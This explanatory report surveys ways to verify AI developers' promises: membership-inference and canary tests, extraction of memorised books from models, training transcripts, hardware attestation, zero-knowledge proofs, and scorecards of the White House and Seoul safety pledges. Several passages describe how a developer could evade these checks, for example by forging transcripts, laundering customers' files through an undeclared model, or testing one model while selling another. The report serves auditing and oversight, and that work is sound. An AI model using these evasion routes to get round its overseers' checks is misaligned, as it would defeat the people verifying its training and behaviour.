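A test with a low false positive rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a publisher tests an archive containing 10,000 articles that a developer never used and 20 that it did. A test with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 100 of the unused articles. If it also catches half of the used ones, only 10 of the roughly 110 flagged articles will be real cases.

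Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a more suspicious score to a randomly chosen text the model was trained on than to a randomly chosen text it wasn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A test can have a fairly high AUC and still identify very few of the training texts at a false positive rate low enough to support an accusation.

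### Why early successes did not hold up

By 2024, several published tests for whether a text was in a large language model's training data appeared to work well. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) checked eight of the datasets that researchers had used to evaluate these tests. They built simple classifiers that used only the texts, with no access to a model, and these did better than the best published tests on all eight datasets.

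The WikiMIA dataset uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as examples of text a model trained on, and pages from after the start of 2023 as examples of text it did not train on. At a 5% false positive rate, the best published test caught 43.2% of the pages used in training, a program that looked for dates in the text caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%. The published tests may therefore have been detecting how old the articles were rather than whether the model had trained on them.

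Some researchers tried to avoid this by comparing scientific papers from the month before a model's data cutoff with papers from the month after. But the later papers, from March 2023, were still about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a marker for submissions to a conference with a deadline that month.

### How well the best tests perform

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, removed the difference between used and unused texts by drawing both at random from the same collection. They also used a test that required much more computation. For each text, they compared the loss of the model under test with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained on the text and some not. In all, they trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion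 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

When the models trained on their data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Training one model on its data ten times raised its AUC to 0.797. Changing the random order of the training data could easily change the verdict on an individual text. In one experiment, half of all the texts had been used in training. Of the 1,000 texts that looked most likely to have been used, 287 had not been.

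Two studies from October 2026 tested larger or more realistic models. Both used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on versions with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It matched the texts used in training with unused texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. After this matching, a classifier that saw only the texts did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

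The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, adjusts the loss for how easily the text can be compressed. Tests worked far better on curated maths problems, sometimes almost perfectly, but those have little in common with a customer's emails. Larger models were somewhat easier to test, though the average AUC rose only from 0.60 to 0.61 between 13 billion and 32 billion parameters. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts, the AUC of one test changed by 0.42.

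Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to a controlled experiment. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the last stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with the chosen documents inserted. For comparison, they used the institute's own model, which had seen the same data apart from the insertions.

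Training the model once on documents it had never seen had a small but clear effect, equivalent on average to raising the probability of each correct token from 50% to about 51%. With the twin for comparison, the standard test had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of the used documents at a 1% false positive rate. A refined score caught 8.8%, and tests without a comparison model caught at most 1.6%. In the publisher's archive above, the standard test would be expected to find fewer than one of the 20 used articles and wrongly flag about 100 others.

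Short posts from question-and-answer websites were easier to detect. The standard test detected 52% of them when the researchers set a separate threshold for that type of document.

The results were much better for collections. With the twin, the test needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used one document from each pair, at a 5% false positive rate. With an earlier published version of the model for comparison, it needed 87 pairs. This is encouraging because a promise not to train on customers' files usually covers thousands of documents.

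The comparison documents must be of the same kind as the documents being tested. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with website posts, none of which had been used to train the model. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the developer had used the papers. The model had trained on many other papers, which made all scientific papers more predictable to it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already described how an accused company could embarrass an outside auditor in court by showing that the auditor's test also flags texts that merely resemble the company's training data.

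### The unknown false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that improving tests of this kind would not solve the problem. To accuse a developer credibly, a tester has to show that the test would rarely accuse an innocent one. That requires knowing how the model would have scored the text if the developer had trained it on the same data without that text. For a commercial model, outsiders know neither the full training data nor the exact procedure, and they could not afford to repeat the training.

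Testers therefore estimate the false positive rate from other texts that they know the developer did not use. This estimate can be badly wrong even if those texts resemble the document being tested. For example, a model that was not trained on a document might still have a 50% chance of showing a very low loss on it because of randomness in training. If the model shows a high loss on every comparison document, the tester will estimate a false positive rate of zero when the true rate for this document is 50%.

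An author might instead compare how well a model predicts a published text and unpublished alternatives, but publication can skew the comparison by changing the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because its training data would include reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about him.

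The argument is convincing for published texts and closed models, but weaker when the training recipe is public. Banaei and colleagues found that a model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as useful for comparison as the exact twin. However, a developer's promises are already easier to check if it publishes its data and recipe. The Harry Potter objection also matters less for private files, since other people are unlikely to have written about them.

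### Planting a random text

Zhang and colleagues recommend a test whose false positive rate the tester can calculate without retraining anything. The tester creates N random texts, called canaries, picks one of them at random and puts only that one where the developer might collect it. After the developer releases a new model, the tester ranks all N by the model's loss, starting with the lowest. If the planted canary has rank r, the p-value is

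p = r/N.

If the developer had not trained on the planted canary, the probability that it would rank in the top r of the N canaries is r/N. For any model, only r canaries can occupy those places, and without training on the planted canary, the model's ranking doesn't depend on which one the tester picked at random.

Suppose a law firm creates 1,000 random strings, adds one at random to a memo, and uploads the memo to an AI service that promises not to train on customers' files. The firm keeps the other 999 strings private. If the planted string later ranks first among the 1,000, then N = 1,000 and r = 1, so p = 1/1,000, or 0.001. If it ranks 40th, p = 0.04, which is much weaker evidence that the service trained on the memo.

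A random string in a firm's memo is very unlikely to have reached the developer from the public web unless someone leaked the memo, whereas an ordinary document could have. The firm would still have to show that it had not opted in to training.

The firm should give a third party its list and its choice before uploading anything. Otherwise the developer could object that the firm looked at the rankings first and then claimed to have planted the top-ranked entry. If 1,000 customers each test a developer that kept its promise, about one will see their canary rank first by luck. Planting several canaries largely solves this problem, because the chance that two independent canaries each rank first out of 1,000 by luck is one in a million.

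Real documents can work in the same way if the customer uses coin flips, as in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. The customer would pair up similar files, flip a coin to decide which file in each pair to upload, and later check which one the model predicts better. If the developer has kept its promise, the model is equally likely to predict either file better, so the chance that it predicts the uploaded file better in all of ten pairs is 1 in 1,024. Some files are naturally more predictable than others, though, so the customer would probably need many more pairs.

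Publishers can also watermark their text by subtly favouring certain words according to a secret key. A model trained on enough of this text will favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues report that this is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but a single customer's files would make up far less than that.

A canary test with a p-value of 0.001 would give the FTC a good reason to demand the developer's training records, though a result from any of these methods carries no penalty by itself.

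### Getting a model to reproduce a text

Outputting a long passage from a private document is stronger evidence that a model was trained on it than an unusually low loss. Zhang and colleagues explain why by estimating the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a passage is 50 tokens long and each token has only two equally plausible choices, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible passages. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have about a one in a trillion chance of getting the right one by luck.

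Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this approach to 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, since a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would have only about a 0.5% probability of producing all 50.

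Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. At the thresholds they reported, the researchers could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by an author who sued Meta, from each model.

Cooper and colleagues also checked for false positives by testing Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came anywhere near the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce parts of one such book, but only famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible, that it had very likely learned from other sources.

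Researchers can also extract long passages from commercial chatbots. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 76.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3.

The length of the match is crucial. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper, one of the researchers behind both book studies, criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That figure counted matches of only five words, such as "two cups on the table", and came from generating about 100 times as much text as the book contained. The prompts also included detailed summaries that could give away some of the wording. Cooper says the accepted minimum is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, though he accepts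 that the paper's longest matches are genuine. He published his criticism because people involved in or considering lawsuits wanted to cite the paper.

Even a genuine extract does not show whether the developer got the text from a pirate library, a scanned copy or a fan's website. A private memo has fewer possible sources, but a model is much less likely to reproduce it, because models more often memorise texts that appear many times in their training data.

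### What a negative result shows

A negative result for one document is almost no evidence that the developer kept its promise. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used a document, and applies the test that catches 3.8% of used documents at a 1% false positive rate. If the test finds nothing, the outsider's estimate should fall only to about 49%. A negative result for a collection can be much more informative. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting a used collection and a 5% false positive rate, a negative result would lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%.

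Failure to extract a text is even weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the texts that their test had correctly identified as training data, and could not recover any of them with meaningful probability. The easiest text to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

During ordinary data cleaning, developers often filter out text that looks like gibberish. This could remove a random canary but leave the rest of the customer's memo in the training data. The test would then miss the broken promise. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that read naturally but are easy for a model to memorise, which should help. The tester would still need to choose the canary at random from equally natural alternatives for the p-value to be valid.

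Developers also remove duplicates, and the test is much better at detecting repeated documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, it detected 6% of scientific papers that the model was trained on once, 41% of those it was trained on four times and 79% of those it was trained on eight times, at a false positive rate of about 1%. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 100 pairs at most levels of repetition. But they suggest that a customer who plants the same canary in eight files would lose most of the benefit of repeating it if the developer kept only one copy.

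Paraphrased training data is harder to detect. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased text may keep sensitive information without matching the original wording. A developer that broke its promise by training on summaries of customers' files might still pass every test described here.

A developer could deliberately mislead testers. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that someone who can alter the training data can push the accuracy of membership tests well below chance. But the training that turns a model into a chatbot does not hide much by itself. When Banaei and colleagues repeated the institute's full procedure for this training, 89% of the average effect of seeing a document remained.

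### The access a tester needs

Extraction can work with only the text a chatbot returns. Loss-based tests, including the canary test in its usual form, need the probability the model gives to each token. Some developers provide these probabilities through their API, but Ahmed and colleagues did not have access to them for the commercial models they studied. A developer could therefore prevent most of these tests by withholding the probabilities.

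Access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, is better still because the tester can then calculate the probabilities without relying on the developer to report them accurately. But the tester also needs a good comparison model, and training one requires the developer's training procedure and data close to what the developer used.

The tester also needs access to the right model. A customer can test the models a developer sells, but not those it uses only for research or has deleted, as Clarifai says it did. A regulator with access to the training data could search it for the canary and would barely need statistics, provided the developer could prove that this was the data it had used.

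## Having the developer prove what a model was trained on

A regulator that searches a developer's training data for a customer's file needs to know that the developer has handed over all of the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The developer gives a verifier a *training transcript*, which contains the training data, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). The verifier then looks for signs that the transcript is false.

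Repeating the whole training run would be the surest check, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. The protocol therefore uses tests that need little computing power on the entire transcript and reruns only parts of the training.

### How the protocol works

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each document. It joins the hashes together, adds a number of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get a *seed*: s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r). Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, r is the developer's number, and ∘ means joining end to end.
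2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which the developer trains on the documents.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints. The training between two checkpoints is a *segment*.
4. The developer gives the transcript to the verifier, who recomputes the seed and rejects the transcript if the starting weights don't match.
5. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment and lists the suspicious ones.
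6. The verifier reruns the suspicious segments and some random ones. Each rerun starts from one checkpoint, uses the declared data, and should end very close to the next checkpoint.

The seed prevents a developer from inventing a false training history for a finished model. Without it, the developer could even claim that training began with the finished weights. Deleting one customer's file from the declared data would change the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of all the other documents, so the checkpoints would no longer match the declared history. Only a rerun, however, can expose a file that the developer never hashed but added during training.

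The main test that needs little computation uses memorisation, which here means a model's lower loss on text it has trained on. The verifier measures it by subtracting the model's loss on a document from its average loss on documents held out of training. Because the effect fades as training continues, each checkpoint should show the strongest memorisation of the segment just before it. Choi and colleagues calculated that testing 1% of the data in this way would add 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting reruns.

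Reruns need some tolerance, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. To measure the error, the verifier divides the distance between the rerun's result and the declared checkpoint by the average of their distances from the previous checkpoint. If the weights moved 100 units during the segment and the rerun ended 1 unit away from the declared checkpoint, the error is about 1%.

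The idea of rerunning steps comes from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for showing that someone did the work of training a model. cleverhans' *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) describes a tolerance about 100 times smaller than the typical difference between two separately trained models. Other researchers later found ways to forge these records with less computation than honest training takes, as *SciCheck* (2026) notes. Choi and colleagues designed the seed partly to block such forgeries. They also had to assume a more determined cheat, since a developer hiding its data might use more computation on a forgery than on training.

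### The false transcripts they tested

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18 segments. They then simulated four kinds of cheating:

| False transcript | How a verifier could detect it |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another, hiding the second run's early data | The weights jump at the join, and the model has not memorised the segments before it |
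| Adds invented checkpoints to smooth out that jump | The invented checkpoints have not memorised the data declared for them |
| Lists data the developer skipped | Too few of the listed documents show memorisation |
| Omits extra data the developer used | A rerun ends at different weights |

The last kind is the one that matters for a promise not to train on customers' files. The memorisation test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which missing documents to test. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more text from GitHub, a site for sharing code, to a single segment. In both cases the weights changed by an unusually large amount during that segment, and a rerun confirmed the discrepancy.

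But 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens, while a customer's memo might have a few thousand. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations. It would also miss small direct edits to the weights. A developer might hide larger additions by training more gently than it reported, though nobody had tested whether this would damage the model.

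### How many segments to rerun

Suppose a transcript has 10,000 segments, of which 100 are false, and the verifier reruns 300 at random. Each segment rerun has about a 99% chance of being genuine, so the verifier has about a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, chance of missing all the false ones and a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment is false, the chance of finding it is 300 in 10,000, or 3%.

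| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 reruns find one | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Rerunning 300 segments costs about 3% as much as the original training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang use a budget of $100 million for a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At that budget, the reruns would cost about $3 million, and finding a single false segment with 95% confidence would cost about $95 million.

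This makes transcripts much better for catching widespread violations than isolated ones. A developer that secretly trained on all its customers' chats would probably mix them throughout the run, so nearly every segment would be false and a few reruns might be enough to detect it. If it had instead used one law firm's memo, it would have falsified only one segment, and even if the verifier happened to rerun that segment, the difference could be smaller than the tolerance.

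The tolerance is the easier of these two problems to fix. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that developers can make training exactly repeatable, which added 1.6% to 8.2% to the running time for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The verifier could then demand an exact match, and a single undeclared memo would make a rerun fail, provided the verifier picked the right segment to rerun.

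### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replaced occasional checkpoints with a running record. At every update to the model, their software records a hash of the data and a compressed summary of the weights. It links each entry to the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. It also repeats a random 1% of updates during training. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

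Anyone can then check whether a particular text appears in the record. Liu and Sharma found that their system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to corrupt a model's behaviour. The statistical tests of Choi and colleagues missed such additions, but Choi and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation and relied on reruns to find them. If undeclared data went into just one update, checking 1% of updates would still have about a 1% chance of catching it.

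The system also depends on a checking program that runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't copy or alter it undetected. That assumption may be reasonable for academic papers, their main concern, but it is a strong one to make about a company with skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake.

Choi and colleagues avoid this assumption by giving the verifier the developer's data, code and weights, which the developer may not want an outsider to have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing the reruns in a data centre both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly suggests using computers with no outside connection. According to Lawfare,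 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a system for private checks in which each party could inspect the checking code.

### Hardware attestation and Private Cloud Compute

A chip could take over the role of Liu and Sharma's disguised program. *Hardware attestation*, which is unrelated to an accountant's attestation, has three parts, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe each of them:

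- **A protected area** of the chip runs software and encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change what is inside. Schnabl and colleagues compare it to "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer".
- **A measurement** is a set of hashes identifying the software the chip has loaded.
- **A signature** shows that the measurement came from a genuine chip. The chip makes it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and anyone can check it with the manufacturer's public key.

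A remote user can compare the signed measurement with the hash of software that experts have inspected. If they match, the user knows before sending any data which program will receive it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, works this way on a large scale. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promises that it uses the data only to fulfil the request, does not store it, and cannot access it. Before sending anything, the user's device checks the software on Apple's servers against a public log. If it finds an inconsistency, it withholds the data and alerts the user.

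Unlike every other check so far, this one happens before the company has the data. Google's and Facebook's assessors reported months or years after the event, and OkCupid's users waited more than a decade. If this check fails, Apple never receives the request, and no regulator has to act. If the system works as described, Apple also stores no requests, so it has none to train on later.

The device checks which software the server is running, but not whether that software keeps Apple's promise. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can examine it, and the guarantee depends on how well they do this. Apple also makes the device that performs the check and, for servers in its own data centres, the chips that sign the measurements. A user who thinks Apple might deliberately cheat therefore gets less reassurance than one who worries about a rogue employee or a hacker.

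In June 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google Cloud, its first use of another company's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that the new version relies on protections built by Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple no longer controls all of the hardware, which helps anyone who distrusts Apple, but users now depend on more companies to get their part right. Researchers have found weaknesses in protected hardware before, but because the measurement identifies the software version, users' devices can at least refuse versions with known flaws.

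This design would be harder to copy for other AI services if they keep customers' conversations or documents. Their users would need assurance about every program that can later read the stored files, including any that prepare training data.

### Running a safety test inside the chip

Schnabl and colleagues use the same hardware to check a safety promise. An auditor loads secret test questions into the protected area, and the developer loads its model. The chip runs the test and signs a statement linking the model, the questions and the score. This statement goes into a public log. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them.

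When someone later uses the model, the chip can also sign each answer to show that it came from the model that was tested. Without this, a developer could cheat by testing a cautious model and selling a different one.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's cloud, but it was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Compression probably contributed to a drop in the model's score on a general knowledge test, from 58.9% to 51.4%. The researchers expect that protected graphics chips could reduce the extra cost to about five times that of an ordinary test. Users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the signature would not show whether the auditor had chosen good questions.

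### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The developer first publishes a short code that commits it to the data and the weights. It then expresses a training step as a long list of equations and produces a proof that it knows private values satisfying all of them. If any part of the step were wrong, the proof would almost certainly fail. This requires no trust in a chip manufacturer, but it is extremely slow. The largest model for which anyone appears to have proved a training step has 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof of one step of fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing model. The step used a single training example and changed only a small set of added weights. The proof took 249 seconds on one high-end chip,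 plus 554 seconds for the commitments, and a verifier could check it in under four seconds. Proving such a step takes roughly 1,000 times as long as performing it, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). At 249 seconds each, 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove, even without the commitments, and training a large model from scratch involves far more work.

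*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving how a finished model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. This could help a customer who has planted a canary, because the developer could prove the model's loss on each candidate string without releasing the weights.

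Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs for the largest training runs are feasible if the verifier checks random steps and independently records the traffic between the developer's computers. Nobody has built such a system, but in June 2026 they estimated that a working demonstration was about three years away and would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. They also wrote that no technical means yet existed to check developers' claims about their training runs, which is a problem for the assurance levels in a 2026 audit proposal that would rely on such tools.

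### What a true transcript leaves open

A transcript covers one model. If a developer proves what it trained one version of a chatbot on, its customers still need to know that they are using that version, and the signed answers of Schnabl and colleagues would help show this. If a model began as a copy of an earlier one, as may have happened in the Clarifai case, the proof also requires the earlier model's transcript.

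The protocol also doesn't cover some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the developer can't hash all the data in advance, a limitation that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also raises. Choi and colleagues suggest hashing data in large batches as it arrives, but this works only if each batch is complete before training on it begins. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their design too, although they say it is increasingly important to the abilities of leading models.

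A transcript also doesn't show that the developer obtained its data lawfully, because a hash identifies a file but not its source. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out that widely used datasets often have missing or ambiguous licensing records. A verifier would need receipts, licences and download logs, much like the evidence that the authors' lawyers sought from Anthropic.

The most serious gap is that the developer could train one model on public text, produce a perfect transcript for it, and train a second, undeclared model on customers' files. The developer could then have the undeclared model write new documents based on those files and list these documents as training data for the declared model. The transcript would still be accurate, even though customers' information had reached the declared model.

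Choi and colleagues compare their protocol to inspecting nuclear launchers that a country has declared, rather than monitoring for a secret weapons programme. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes the second kind of check for AI, to show that a data centre is not secretly training a frontier model. But a check designed for frontier training could easily miss the fine-tuning of a small model on one company's files, which takes far less computing power.

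## The White House and Seoul pledges: scoring promises from public evidence

A training transcript can't show whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities, protected it from theft, or gave its safety researchers the computing power it had promised. Outsiders have mostly checked promises like these by reading and scoring what the companies publish. Researchers have done this for two sets of promises that companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024.

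### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

None of the eight commitments has a deadline. The companies said they would start immediately and continue until regulations covered the same issues. In the July text, commitments about particular models apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant systems such as GPT-4. Read literally, this let a company release a model slightly weaker than its best rival's without having to report on it. The version for the September group instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

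Some promises are fairly concrete. Companies agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to publish a report on each significant new model within scope. Other promises, such as "protecting children" and "empowering trust and safety teams", give a checker almost nothing to test. Even the concrete ones rarely set a standard. For example, companies promised red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but did not say how much they would do. Fortune (2023) noted that some pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

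In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included all seven companies from the first White House group, as well as Mistral from France, xAI, and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. Four more companies signed later.

The Seoul text gave each company until the next summit, held in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework had to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. As a last resort, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

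The companies set these thresholds themselves, though under the commitments it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Their promise about outside checks is much weaker, because they only have to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks. A company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved.

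### How the White House pledges scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' own wording. They scored all 16 companies on each indicator, counting only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, news reports or other people's analysis.

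Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers published every score with a justification, so the public can see far more of their reasoning than in any of the redacted FTC assessments. The companies did not choose the scorers or write the criteria.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

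| Commitment | Example of what the researchers looked for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | A watermark or a record of the content's origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | Published safety evaluations | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Steps to protect children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Sharing non-public information with the government | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Tests by outside experts | 35% |
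| Helping with society's greatest challenges | Support for educating students and workers about AI | 35% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | Rewards for people who find unsafe behaviour | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | A programme for detecting insider threats | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, a data analysis company. Palantir scores zero on protecting model weights in the text but all three available points in the tables. This accounts for the difference between 17% and 23%, and the commitment has the lowest average either way.

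The highest average is also less impressive than it looks, because half of the companies made no audio or image models. They had nothing to mark and could receive the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that undermined them. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about companies' claims of compliance. Salesforce cited its reward programme for people who report security flaws, but got no point because it did not say the programme covered its AI systems.

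### Two wider scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, including about their data, their models' risks and how people use the models. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 2023 average of 37.

Companies that mainly sell to other businesses, such as IBM, scored highest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, although they had been among the top six in the White House study, where IBM scored only 53%. A company's rank therefore depends heavily on which questions the scorers ask. It also depends on the company's effort, since those that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index's researchers scored considerably higher.

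The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how to weight the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

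| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Signed the Seoul pledges? | Published a safety framework? | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | No | D- |
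| xAI | F (0.65) | Yes | Yes | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Yes | No | F |

The experts also criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

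The grades are harder to check than the White House scores because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. Some indicators also have little to do with whether a company keeps its promises. A company could lose marks for not answering the institute's own survey, or for not endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, even if it had never promised to do either.

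### A missed deadline that anyone could see

Z.ai and Mistral both promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither had published one almost 16 months after the deadline.

The promise specified a public document and a date, so an outsider could check it without leaked information by looking for the document. Neither company appears to have publicly explained the delay, although Z.ai did answer the institute's survey. A company could in theory use a good framework internally, but that would not fulfill a promise to publish one.

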